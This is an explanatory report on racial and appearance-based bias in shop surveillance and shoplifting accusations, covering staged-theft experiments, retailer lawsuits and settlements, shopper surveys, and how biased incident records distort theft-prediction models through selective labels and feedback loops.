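The students thought worse of the actress for dressing as a hippie when she did nothing wrong, but her clothes made no significant difference to the ratings when she stole. The innocent case matters most for false accusations, because observers have no wrongdoing to judge and may fall back on appearance. But the effect of dress was not significantly larger when she was innocent than when she stole, so the experiment doesn't show that seeing a theft removes that effect.

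The students also thought a conviction would upset the hippie less than the conventional woman. Deseran and Chung concluded that customers report people who seem to have less to lose. If so, some unequal reporting happens because people are more lenient with some shoplifters than others, and teaching staff which cues predict theft would not stop them sparing the well dressed. The students never had to decide whether to report either woman, so this explanation remains a guess.

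Two further studies of staged thefts suggest who is likely to be unfair. In *Attitudes and Behavior toward Hippies*, Steffensmeier and Steffensmeier interviewed the witnesses at home and found that those who wanted more social distance from hippies were more likely to report a hippie thief. In *Advocates of law and order*, the same researchers found that customers who strongly favoured law and order responded more punitively to theft but were less affected by the thief's dress. Readiness to accuse is therefore a separate trait from bias about whom to accuse, and a strict guard may be fairer than a lenient one.

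Other people's opinions can matter more than either trait. In *Situational Cues and Crime Reporting*, Bickman and Green (1977) found that witnesses reported a staged theft much more readily if a confederate called it shoplifting, while signs explaining how to report theft had no effect. A guard who hears a colleague's suspicion over the radio is in a similar position, as perhaps is one who gets an alert from a machine. But the thief in the study did take something, so Bickman and Green didn't test whether a confident remark would also lead people to report an innocent shopper.

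### From staged cases to real shops

Because the researchers chose who made each request or committed each theft, these experiments can show that appearance causes different treatment, which the control-room studies could not. They can't show how often this happens in real shops. The share of witnesses who report a theft depends heavily on the staging. Three quarters of the witnesses to Abele and Nowack's sloppy thief gave a warning, but hardly any of Blankenburg's witnesses reported the theft they saw. Most customers also never ask for a sensor to be removed or return clothes without a receipt, and differences in treatment might be larger or smaller in an ordinary visit.

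Lundman (1978), in *Shoplifting and Police Referral*, studied 664 people whom an American department store caught stealing between 1973 and 1975. The store referred 54% of the non-white thieves to the police and 29% of the white ones. The non-white thieves had also taken more valuable goods, worth $56 on average against $24. When Lundman compared people who had stolen goods of similar value, the racial gap shrank but did not disappear. Hindelang had found little or no effect of race in small grocery and drug stores after accounting for value. Cameron had found effects of both race and sex in a department store, but had not accounted for value.

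Lundman suggested that people reproduce police stereotypes more as their work comes closer to policing, which would explain why store detectives discriminated and grocery clerks did not. Dertke's staged thefts don't fit this explanation well, because ordinary shoppers also treated Black thieves more harshly. Neither Lundman's records nor Steffensmeier and Terry's experiment showed a clear effect of sex on who gets reported. But in the Belgian tests, staff watched Maghrebi men more than Maghrebi women, so sex may matter more for whom staff watch than for whether people report a theft they have seen.

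Gabbidon (2015), in *How to Prevent Profiling*, recommends that shops commission independent audits with trained testers, and adds that a retailer could use a clean result as evidence in court. The value of such a result depends on the number of visits. Suppose staff follow 10% of white testers and 20% of Black testers. An audit with 50 visits by each group would fail to find a statistically significant difference, by the usual standard, about 70% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 200 visits by each group.

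## Lawsuits, settlements and shopper surveys on accusations by staff

An audit may need hundreds of store visits to detect that staff watch some shoppers more closely than others, but a government investigator can ask for the store's records. After complaints from minority customers, the New York Attorney General examined a year of detention data from the department stores Barneys and Macy's. Both settled in August 2014, so no court ruled on the Attorney General's claims.

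### Whom the stores detained

Two Black customers said that staff at Barneys' flagship store had falsely accused them of credit card fraud. According to Legal Newsline's *Barneys and N.Y. AG reach agreement*, shoppers also complained that door guards picked out only minority customers for surveillance, and that detectives disproportionately asked sales staff to reprint receipts after minority customers had paid. Detectives kept following some minority customers after sales staff had identified them as frequent patrons, according to complaints described in Associated Press' *Barneys to pay $525,000 in shopper-profiling probe* (2014). Some salespeople avoided serving minority customers because they didn't want calls from the detectives. Some of the poor service that minority testers get in matched tests may therefore result from the suspicions of security staff rather than those of the salesperson.

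The act-based rule doesn't protect shoppers from being suspected of card fraud. A guard looking for theft must drop the matter once the shopper pays, but a guard looking for fraud treats the payment as the suspicious act. He then has to guess whether the card belongs to the person holding it, and that guess can easily rest on assumptions about who can afford what. The actor Rob Brown, who bought his mother a $1,300 watch at Macy's in 2013, said that police officers handcuffed and held him at the store. They allegedly insisted that his identification was false and that he couldn't afford the watch, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Barneys settles racial profiling suit*.

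Barneys' own data showed that Black and Hispanic shoppers made up a far larger share of the people it detained than of its customers, International Business Times reported. The Attorney General's office concluded that the store had no comprehensive written policy on race-neutral criteria for investigating customers. To settle, Barneys paid $525,000, hired an anti-profiling consultant and agreed to record its investigations, detentions and false stops.

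Macy's detained 1,947 people at its Herald Square store in Manhattan in the year to October 2013, and about 6,000 across the state, according to CBS New York's *Macy's To Pay $650,000 To Settle Racial Profiling Allegations*. The Attorney General's office said the company's data showed significantly higher detention rates for minorities than for white shoppers. The office also collected complaints from 18 minority customers who said Macy's had detained them between 2007 and 2013 although they had stolen nothing.

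Most people whom Macy's wrongly detained probably didn't complain, so eighteen complaints don't show that its error rate was tiny. Some spoke little English and said that staff had refused them an interpreter and made them sign trespass notices they couldn't understand. Macy's own records would give a better measure. It already recorded "Non-Productive Detainments", presumably stops that uncovered no theft, and promised in a letter about the agreement to continue doing so. Dividing these by all stops would give the share of accusations that the store itself accepted were wrong, but the letter doesn't include the figure.

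The company also agreed to record encounters between security staff and customers that don't end in an apprehension, and to log calls from Herald Square sales staff reporting suspicious customers. Those records would cover part of the watching stage, which a count of detentions leaves out. They would still omit anyone a detective followed but didn't speak to.

Macy's had settled a similar case in 2005, for $600,000. At some of its stores, more than 75% of the people detained were Black or Hispanic, well above their share of shoppers, according to Anderson's *Macy's Agrees to Settle Profiling Case*. If, hypothetically, a third of a store's shoppers were Black or Hispanic, they would have been more than six times as likely to be detained as other shoppers. Eliot Spitzer, then the Attorney General, acknowledged that some of those detained may have been guilty, but objected that guards had chosen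 them by race. Guards can profile in deciding whom to watch even if everyone they stop has stolen something.

Macy's denied wrongdoing in 2005, and its officials said that employees had ignored a formal ban on profiling. National Jeweler's *Another dept. store settles racial profiling case* (2014) reports that the agreement expired in 2008 and that the Attorney General's office found the disparity continued afterwards. In 2014 the company again said that its policies strictly prohibited profiling. It may well have had such policies throughout, but a ban does little for customers if guards can ignore it for years.

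*Lord & Taylor Resolves Allegations of Racial Profiling Following AG Investigation* (2018), from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes concerns that four department stores disproportionately targeted Black and Hispanic customers for surveillance and apprehension. Lord & Taylor cooperated, paid $100,000 and agreed to train its staff. The Office gave no detention figures, so outsiders can't judge how large the disproportion was.

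### When another floor counted as the exit

Macy's detectives had to complete five steps before stopping anyone, and the last was to see the shopper leave the store. In 2014 Macy's agreed to abolish a "two floor" exception to that step, which apparently let detectives treat a shopper who carried unpaid goods from floor to floor as if she had left the building. Several of the 18 complaints came from people whom Macy's detained after they rode an escalator with goods in plain view. The Associated Press reported in 2013 that the store had detained another customer, Ayla Gursoy, after she carried two coats in her arms up several flights.

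Honest shoppers in a multi-storey department store often do this, perhaps to match a coat with some shoes or to find a shorter queue. A guard who stopped them was following his employer's act-based rule as written. Retraining him would not have helped, because the rule itself was wrong and any guard who followed it carefully would have made the same stop.

In *Reyes Orellana et al v. Macy's Retail Holdings, Inc. et al*, the federal judge Buchwald (2018) summarised the allegations of eleven people whom Macy's had detained. Cinthia Carolina Reyes Orellana said that staff detained her in July 2014 after she left a fitting room with a few garments and took an escalator to another floor. Samya Moftah said that Macy's detained her a year later over goods she had already bought, a mistake that the approach step of the British rule is meant to prevent.

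The judge also described a form that Macy's detectives filled in for the police. One question was why the detective had stopped someone he had not seen take or hide anything. There could be a good answer, such as that a colleague saw the theft, but staff could also use the question to justify a stop that the act-based rule would forbid. In another question, passing more than one open till and changing floors with *concealed* goods was an accepted alternative to leaving. None of the six main questions covered whether the shopper had brought the item in with her.

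### Signing a confession in order to leave

New York law lets a shop demand money from someone who has stolen from it, even without a conviction. The penalty is five times the price of the goods or $75, whichever is greater, up to $500. A $4 lip balm could lead to a demand for $75. Legislators passed the law in 1991 so that a teenager who paid the shop could avoid a criminal record and the courts would have fewer petty cases. By 2013, at least 27 states had laws letting stores hold and fine suspects, even if prosecutors dropped the charges.

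The shoppers who sued Macy's said that staff promised to let them go if they signed a confession and paid or agreed to pay a penalty, then called the police. Orellana paid $100 in cash and Moftah paid $500 by card, and the police arrested both. Ten of the eleven shoppers signed, and the one who refused was arrested too. Prosecutors or courts later dismissed six of the eleven criminal cases and adjourned a seventh with a view to dismissal. Two people pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct, and the opinion gives no outcome for the other two. The dismissals don't prove that those six were innocent, because courts also drop minor cases for reasons unrelated to guilt.

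The confession was a template in which the signer declared that the statement was voluntary and free of threats or promises. Suppose that 80 of every 100 people a store detains are guilty, that 90% of the guilty sign, and that 80% of the innocent also sign because they want to go home. The signers will include 72 guilty people and 16 innocent ones, so about 82% of them are guilty, barely more than the 80% of all those detained. Anyone who later reads the file will still see a confession.

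In *Orellana v Macy's Retail Holdings, Inc* (Mendez, 2016), a New York judge barred Macy's from demanding these payments while suspects were in its custody. He issued a preliminary injunction, which meant he thought the shoppers were likely to win and needed protection before a trial. One statute let Macy's detain people briefly to investigate and another let it seek money, but he objected to combining these powers because neither statute provided for demanding money from someone who couldn't leave. He also noted that a detective's written account gave the police grounds for arrest without any investigation of their own, and he compared the process to an "assembly line". Macy's replied that it had already stopped demanding payment in its stores, according to ABA Journal's *Judge bars Macy's from detaining and fining alleged shoplifters*.

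The judge refused to stop the company's law firm from sending demand letters, because the statute permits them. Orellana had received two in September 2014, asking for a further $199.80. In federal court, Buchwald let several of the shoppers' claims proceed, including false imprisonment and fraud, but rejected others. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, would break the law.

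### The frozen self-checkout

In November 2016, security stopped Lesleigh Nurse as she was leaving a Walmart in Alabama with her groceries. She said she had paid at a self-checkout, where the scanner froze and she had to ask an employee for help. Staff didn't accept this, and the police arrested her. The court dismissed the case a year later, after a Walmart employee failed to respond to a subpoena, according to CBS News' *Woman falsely arrested for shoplifting at Walmart is awarded $2.1 million*. She still got letters threatening a lawsuit unless she paid $200. In 2021 a jury awarded her $2.1 million.

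By Nurse's account, the mistake was at the non-payment step. A shopper who has trouble with a machine can look as if she is skipping items, but Nurse said an employee had helped her, and that employee could have supported or corrected her story.

The jury rejected her claims of false arrest, false imprisonment, malicious prosecution and slander, according to Legal Reader, although headlines presented the award as compensation for a false arrest. The award therefore probably rested on the demands for money. Staff can have reasonable grounds to stop someone who turns out to have paid, but the company has much less excuse for pursuing her after the criminal case has collapsed. Walmart said it planned to appeal.

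An innocent person may still pay, because $200 is less than most lawyers would charge to contest the letter. A trial witness testified that Walmart makes hundreds of millions of dollars from such settlements, according to Associated Press' *Walmart said she shoplifted; jury awards her $2.1 million*. The company gets the same $200 whether the accusation is true or false, so the letters give it little reason to check. The threat of a lawsuit gives it some reason, but only 10,500 payments of $200 would cover a $2.1 million award.

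### Pressure to make apprehensions

Zaire Lamarr-Arruz and Mominna Ansoralli, who guarded New York branches of the pharmacy chain CVS in 2013, alleged that a quota for apprehensions encouraged them to stop shoppers under false pretences. They also said that managers used slurs about the minority customers they wanted guards to apprehend. CVS disputed their account of a hostile workplace, but a federal judge refused to decide the case in its favour without a trial, Courthouse News Service reported. In a separate suit in 2015, four former CVS detectives said that supervisors had told them to profile Black and Hispanic shoppers. CVS said it was shocked and didn't tolerate discrimination. Neither the judge's ruling nor the 2015 allegations established that a quota existed.

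Such a quota would affect innocent shoppers even if no manager mentioned race. The hesitant guard from the signal detection examples flagged 2.4 thieves and 22 honest people among 1,000 shoppers. If his manager wants him to flag twice as many thieves and his judgement is no better, he must accept weaker evidence and will flag about 69 honest people, three times as many as before. He could instead watch more people, but he may not have time.

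Some retailers discourage wrongful stops by disciplining the detectives who make them, up to dismissal. That should make detectives more careful if the store finds out about their mistakes. But a detective who needs more apprehensions and fears complaints has a reason to stop people who are unlikely to complain, such as those who speak little English or don't know their rights.

### Shoppers whom nobody detained

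Store records of detentions would not have included the case of Michael Mangum, a Black man who was shopping at a Walmart in Wood Village, Oregon, in 2020. He said that an employee spied on him, ordered him to leave and called the police when he refused. In 2022 a jury awarded him $400,000 in ordinary damages and $4 million in punitive damages, according to Simonson's *A Black customer was awarded $4.4 million in damages*. Walmart called the verdict excessive and unsupported by the evidence. It said that its security staff had never stopped Mangum and that he had interfered with employees.

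KIRO 7's *Walmart ordered to pay $4.4M in Oregon racial profiling lawsuit* reports that Mangum claimed Walmart negligently kept the employee on and that someone had called the police with improper intent. By his account, the error came at the watching stage, and the act-based rule never applied because nobody tried to detain him. The verdict also shows that ejecting a shopper can be expensive.

Few shoppers accused by staff sue, and those who sue have unusually strong evidence, serious losses or a willing lawyer. A survey can reach the rest, as well as people who have never had any trouble, so researchers can use it to estimate what share of shoppers are accused, which they can't do from lawsuits alone. But a survey measures what shoppers noticed and how they interpreted it. A shopper may mistake an attentive salesperson for a guard, and someone an operator follows on camera for ten minutes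 will usually not notice.

The wording of the question can also change the apparent size of a racial gap. Suppose that staff noticeably follow white shoppers on 1% of visits and Black shoppers on 2%, and that each visit is independent. The share of shoppers who have been followed at least once in *n* visits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance on a single visit:

| Period the question covers | White shoppers followed | Black shoppers followed | Ratio |
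| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last 4 visits | 3.9% | 7.8% | 2.0 |
| Last 50 visits | 39% | 64% | 1.6 |
| Last 200 visits | 87% | 98% | 1.1 |

Asking shoppers whether they have *ever* been followed would almost hide the difference, even though Black shoppers in this example are followed twice as often throughout. Asking about the past month preserves the ratio and relies less on memory, but it needs a large sample because few people will say yes. Asking whether staff treated them unfairly *because of race* also requires them to judge motive, which they usually can't check. People who have been followed before may be quicker to see race as the reason, and they may also be right more often, so a difference in answers doesn't show which group judges motive better.

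A survey question about support for "profiling" combines two opinions if it doesn't separate watching customers from stopping them. A respondent may think it reasonable for a guard to glance at certain customers but object to searching them. Even clear majority support for profiling would not show that race helps guards find thieves. A survey of a store's current customers would not give a fair account of how it treats people either, because those it treated worst may have stopped shopping there.

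## How recorded suspicion becomes biased training data

Incident files also omit shoppers whom no one found suspicious, so a developer who trains a model on these files has no outcomes for those shoppers. If staff watched one group more closely than another, the model may reproduce the difference, amplify it or reverse it, depending on whom the developer counts as innocent and how the shop uses the scores.

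### Two groups that steal equally often

Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers in a month, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 2% of each group steal. Staff watch 4% of group A and 10% of group B, the same 2.5-to-1 ratio that Norris and Armstrong estimated for Black and white people in County Town. Within each group, staff choose whom to watch no better than at random, and they catch every theft by someone they are watching.

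| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shoppers | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Thieves | 160 | 40 |
| Shoppers watched | 320 | 200 |
| Thefts recorded (average) | 6.4 | 4 |
| Recorded thefts as a share of all shoppers | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| Recorded thefts as a share of shoppers watched | 2% | 2% |

Group B makes up 20% of the shoppers but 38% of the recorded thieves, although every record is accurate.

The last two rows count the same thefts but divide them by different totals. A developer makes this choice when deciding which shoppers count as "normal". If everyone without a theft record counts as innocent, the normal examples include about 190 thieves whom nobody was watching, and a model trained on them will rate group B as 2.5 times as risky as group A. This can happen without group labels if the model can detect the difference from faces or clothes in the footage. If the developer uses only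 the 520 people whom staff watched, both groups show a theft rate of 2%, which is correct.

The mistake is easy to make, because an ordinary afternoon's footage with no reported incident looks like a safe source of "normal" clips.

### Labels that exist only for some people

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get one. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will turn up for a hearing only if a judge releases them, so nobody can directly check a model's predictions for defendants who stayed in jail. The paper's method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people the most lenient judges released and has the model choose which of them to jail until its jailing rate matches a stricter judge's. It then compares the model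 with that judge on how many released defendants failed to appear.

A retail chain could try something similar with guards who watch many shoppers and guards who watch few, if customers reach them more or less at random. But a court at least has a list of the people it jailed, while few shops could list the customers whom nobody followed or whom a guard followed and let go. Better statistical methods help only where such records exist. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes newer methods for selective labels, which their developers demonstrated in a criminal justice setting.

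Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, worked out mathematically when a model inherits the bias of the people who produced its data. In their model, police search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband, but accept weaker evidence against Black people. Officers also notice things, such as a pedestrian's manner, that never reach the data. The outcome depends on what the developer trains the model to predict:

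| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Rates in the shop example (A, B) | Effect of more bias among staff or police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether someone chose to watch or search the person | Everyone | 4%, 10% | The model inherits it |
| Whether someone found theft or contraband, with "no" for anyone not watched or searched | Everyone | 0.08%, 0.2% | The model inherits it |
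| Whether the person was guilty | Only those watched or searched | 2%, 2% | The model can reverse it |

The reversal happens only if staff have some skill at spotting thieves, and staff in the shop example have so far had none. The Atlanta observers' bias could have worked the same way, making the group they over-watched look more honest. If staff first watch shoppers who behave oddly, then fill the extra places for group B with people who look ordinary, a smaller share of the watched B shoppers than of the watched A shoppers will steal. If the data doesn't record the odd behaviour, a model trained on the watched shoppers will rate group A as riskier, which is also wrong.

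Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They took people the police had actually searched and simulated searching only half of them, lowering the threshold for Black people until they made up 95% of the searches instead of 80%. As the bias grew, a model trained only on people searched in the simulation placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the models trained on everyone placed more.

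This result is a good reason not to assume that biased staff always produce a model biased the same way. It helps shops little, though, because training only on watched shoppers requires a record of every watch that found no theft, and a model trained on the files that are easier to use inherits the staff's bias. Rambachan and Roth also assume that the recorded outcome is true. Suppose, in the shop example, that staff wrongly record 1% of the honest people they watch in group A as thieves, and 3% in group B. The recorded theft rates among watched shoppers become 3.0% in group A and 4.9% in group B, and the model inherits the bias even with the best choice of training data.

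### When the scores decide whom staff watch

In the second month, the shop uses the model's scores to allocate the same 520 watches. If it allocates them in proportion to recorded risk, group B gets 2.5 times as much attention per person as group A, so the shop again watches 4% of A and 10% of B. The new records match the old ones, and the next month's will too, even if all the original guards have left.

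Most alert systems don't share out attention so evenly. They rank people, or flag those above a cut-off, and staff respond to the highest scores. To represent a moderate version of this, let the attention each group gets per person be proportional to the square of its risk in the latest month's records:

| Month | Share of A watched | Share of B watched | B's share of recorded thieves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
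| 1 | 4.0% | 10.0% | 38% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 15.9% | 61% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 23.6% | 91% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 25.9% | 99.7% |

If staff watched only people with the highest scores, they would ignore group A from the second month. Under all of these rules, staff catch an average of 10.4 thieves a month because the groups steal equally often, so the manager would see no drop in performance to suggest a problem. Meanwhile, the chance that an honest shopper in group B is watched rises from one in ten to one in four.

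Researchers have studied this loop mainly in predictive policing, which uses past crime records to forecast where police should patrol. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied a published algorithm from the vendor PredPol to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although estimates based on a national health survey showed drug use spread fairly evenly across the city. The algorithm's predictions for each day of 2011 would have sent police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those extra crimes to its data. The gap between the predictions for targeted and other areas kept growing.

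Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and used crime reports instead of arrests. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the human rights data group HRDAG, Lum answered that the study's records included reports without an arrest. Lum had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison. The loop doesn't depend on the survey estimates, since extra discoveries in targeted areas would make even representative data unrepresentative. But the 20% is an assumption, and a shop's loop would be weaker if its staff found few extra thefts by looking harder.

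*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explains the loop with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in one area and black balls for those in another. Each day someone draws a ball and an officer visits the area of that colour. The ball then goes back, with another of the same colour if the officer found a crime. If crime is equally common in both areas, the police never learn this, because the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start.

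The same urn model applies if staff watch one person at a time and choose which group to watch by drawing at random from past theft records. If shops start with six records for group A and four for group B, roughly the first month's figures, group B's eventual share of the watching would fall between 14% and 70% in 95 out of 100 shops. A fair share would be 20%. Staff at two branches with the same customers could therefore reach quite different conclusions about who steals, with years of records to support them.

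If the areas' crime rates differ at all, the urn eventually sends every officer to the area with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of rates of 10% and 11%, but with a difference that small, this can take a very long time. In a rough calculation from the same model, starting with ten records for each area, the 10% area has about 35 billion records by the time the 11% area holds nine tenths of the total. For differences this small, chance in the early records matters much more than the runaway effect. Larger differences and discarding old records speed up the process. In a simulation with Oakland data, in which each ball had a 1% chance of vanishing each day, the urn came to send all the police to an area that should have received 57% of them.

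Including crimes that residents report reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it. It helps because those reports don't depend on where police go. The equivalent for shops is to include thefts that customers report, but these reports are also biased, since white shoppers in the staged thefts of the 1970s were more willing to report a Black thief than a white one.

Predictive software is not always worse than the practice it replaces. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot spots policing, the older practice of patrolling areas with high recorded crime. Both developed feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some runs the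 extra policing fell on white neighbourhoods. The paper also describes a field trial in Los Angeles that found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when analysts chose the patrol areas and days when an algorithm did. The trial did not test for a feedback loop that builds up over long use.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies feedback loops in general and similarly concludes that they can preserve, reinforce or reduce bias. In the shop example, the effect depends on the rule for dividing attention, so a buyer should ask how staff will use the scores as well as how accurate they are.

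### Small differences in watching, large ones in false alerts

Unequal watching can harm honest people even without a feedback loop. Suppose a shop adopts a rule that seems cautious, flagging only people whom staff have watched on at least three of their last ten visits. Each customer makes ten visits, and staff watch honest people from group A on 4% of visits and from group B on 10%, independently each time. The shop would then flag about 0.6% of honest people from group A and 7% from group B.

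| Visits on which staff must have watched someone | Honest people flagged in A | Honest people flagged in B | Ratio | B's share of all honest people flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 34% | 65% | 1.9 | 33% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 26% | 4.5 | 53% |
| 3 | 0.62% | 7.0% | 11 | 74% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 29 | 88% |

A stricter rule flags fewer honest people in both groups but makes the ratio between the groups much worse. Someone in group B is 2.5 times as likely to be watched on one visit, and that difference compounds when the rule requires three such visits.

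*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) derives this effect for systems that flag people who match enough items on a list of suspicious attributes. In one example, a system checks 100 attributes and flags anyone who matches three or more, in two neighbourhoods with 100,000 innocent people each. In the example, heavier surveillance makes a chance match on each attribute four times as likely in one neighbourhood (2% against 0.5%). That neighbourhood gets about 32,300 false alerts, 23 times as many as the roughly 1,400 in the other.

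Pollanen concludes that no adjustment of the threshold can remove the disparity and that only equal surveillance would. This holds for a single threshold applied to everyone. A shop could narrow the gap by requiring more watched visits before it flagged someone in group B, but it would then be openly applying different rules by race and would have to record every customer's race. Pollanen's result is mathematical, and real visits are less independent than in the model. A guard who remembers someone from last week will watch them again, which probably increases the number of honest people flagged repeatedly.

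Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* that the US Internal Revenue Service audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, even though it doesn't know taxpayers' race when it selects them.

### Asking what is there or asking whether it breaks a rule

Even if a developer had footage of every shopper, someone would have to label it, and the labels depend on how the question is worded. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested this with four invented rules: a dress code for an office or school, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in flats and a code for online comments. Each rule banned three features, such as high skin exposure or high sugar content. For each rule, 20 people labelled each of 2,000 pictures or comments in each of two conditions.

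One group of labellers marked which features each item had, without seeing the rule. The researchers then applied the rule, counting an item as a violation if a labeller had ticked any of the three features. The other group read the rule, said whether each item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer. Logically, the two methods should agree.

The share of labellers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the two conditions by about 10 percentage points on average for clothing and comments, and by about 20 for meals and dogs. The factual question usually produced more violations. For 11 of the 12 features, labellers were also more likely to say that the feature was present when nobody had mentioned a rule. The two conditions gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals on which labellers disagreed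 most.

Lack of context didn't explain the gap. Another group answered the factual questions after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, and their answers still differed from those of people who judged whether the clothes broke the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people judging the rule give borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation may hurt someone, while a wrong description does little harm. In signal detection terms, they would be using a stricter criterion.

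The difference carried over to models trained on the factual labels. They were less accurate at predicting people's direct judgements than models trained on those judgements, and wrongly reported more violations. The loss of accuracy was about as large as that from scrambling 20% to 40% of the training labels, or throwing away 50% to 95% of the training data. For comments, training a small model on direct judgements instead raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while switching to a larger model but keeping the factual labels raised accuracy by only 2.1%.

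The same thing could happen with theft footage. A developer might pay people to mark clips in which a hand puts an item into a bag, then label all of those clips "shoplifting". If the same people were instead asked whether a shopper was stealing, they might notice that she was using her own shopping bag and hadn't reached the till yet. If the pattern from the experiment holds, a model trained on those labels would accuse more people than a human judge would.

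How strongly this finding holds for theft is unknown. Balagopalan and colleagues left out features that depend on intent, and most doubtful cases in a shop depend on intent. Their labellers were also online workers with no stake in the outcome. A guard with an apprehension quota, or one who has just heard a colleague's suspicion over the radio, may not give anyone the benefit of the doubt. Asking people for a direct judgement is better only if they judge carefully and fairly.

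### What hit rates can reveal

Investigators often test for unequal treatment by checking how often suspicion proved correct. The economist Gary Becker proposed this approach, called an outcome test, for bank loans, and researchers now often apply it to police searches. They compare hit rates, the share of searches that find something, which is the same measure as precision. If searches of Black drivers find contraband less often than searches of white drivers, police are probably searching Black drivers on weaker evidence. The test doesn't need an estimate of who was on the road, the kind of figure that made the control-room studies hard to interpret.

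In the shop example, the test detects no bias even though staff watch group B 2.5 times as closely, because the hit rate is 2% for both groups. The test assumes that staff rank people by how suspicious they seem and lower the bar for a group they dislike. If staff instead follow more people from that group without any skill at choosing among them, the hit rate doesn't change. Hit rates for stops would be even less useful. If the shop's act-based rule works perfectly, everyone stopped has stolen something, so the hit rate is 100% for both groups however unfairly staff chose whom to watch.

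The test can also find bias where there is none. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. The hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers, so the test wrongly indicates bias against Black drivers. Bias would show in the results for people who were only just suspicious enough to search, but the hit rate averages over everyone searched, including those far above the threshold. This cause of error is called infra-marginality.

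This could easily happen in shops. Simoiu and colleagues point out that innocent people who expect discrimination may act as nervously as guilty ones, which makes guilt harder to detect in that group. In another hypothetical case, police search 71% of one group and 64% of another, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. Two explanations fit these figures equally well, and no analysis of the four numbers can show which is right. Officers may set a lower bar for searching the first group (30% against 35%), or they may set a lower bar for the second group (25% against 30%), whose guilty members are easier to spot.

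Researchers have tried several fixes. Simoiu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates how much suspicion police require before searching members of each group. Using 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that simple hit rates can mislead in practice as well as in theory. Their estimates depend on assumptions about the shape of the risk curves. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, proposed considering hit rates and search rates together. If police search a group more often but find contraband in a smaller share of those searches, they conclude that the group faces a lower bar for being searched. They proved that this is correct provided that the probability of a person belonging to a given group consistently rises or consistently falls as risk rises. The condition held approximately in data on lending, law students,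 bail and police stops. They applied the test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian police agencies and found widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

The condition can fail when risk is much easier to judge in one group than in the other, as in the 71% and 64% example, and nobody has checked whether it holds for shoppers. In the worked example, the combined test would be inconclusive because the hit rates are equal. To use the test, a shop would first have to log every watch, including those in which staff found nothing.

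### Choosing whom to watch by lot

Staff can remove the cause of the problem by following shoppers picked by a rule that ignores appearance, such as every twentieth person through the door. In the example, the same 520 watches spread evenly would cover 416 people from group A and 104 from group B. Staff would record about 8.3 thefts by group A and 2.1 by group B, so group B would make up 20% of the recorded thieves, which is the correct share. This result doesn't depend on the guards' threshold for suspicion, because guards no longer choose whom to watch.

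The sample also supplies true examples of normal shopping. A developer can run a model on everyone in the sample, including people the model doesn't flag, and calculate its recall and false positive rate for each group.

A shop can keep targeted watching and still get this benefit if it knows each person's chance of being watched. It then counts each recorded theft as one divided by that chance. The 6.4 thefts in group A, at a 4% chance, count as 160, and the 4 in group B, at 10%, count as 40, which are the true numbers of thieves. Survey statisticians have long used this weighting. Ensign and colleagues proposed a version for policing that discards some records from heavily patrolled areas, and in their simulations it brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The method works only if everyone has some chance of being watched and the shop knows that chance. The shop can know it when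 people are picked by random draw, but not when a guard follows a hunch.

The IRS already has data from random audits. According to Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, researchers studying the racial gap in audits built a model of tax risk from this data, not from audits the agency's software had selected.

The main obstacle, which the covert researchers also faced, is that thefts are rare. Detecting that one group steals twice as often as another takes about 1,500 shoppers from each. A branch that set aside a tenth of its watches would follow about ten people from group B a month, so it would need about twelve years. A chain that pooled results from 100 such branches could finish in about six weeks.

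Random selection determines whom staff watch, but staff still have to interpret what they see. If they miss more thefts in one group, or accuse more of its honest shoppers, the sample will contain the same error. A chain would therefore also need to test its observers with staged thefts and staged honest visits.

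## Face-matching watchlists in shops: how wrong accusations arise

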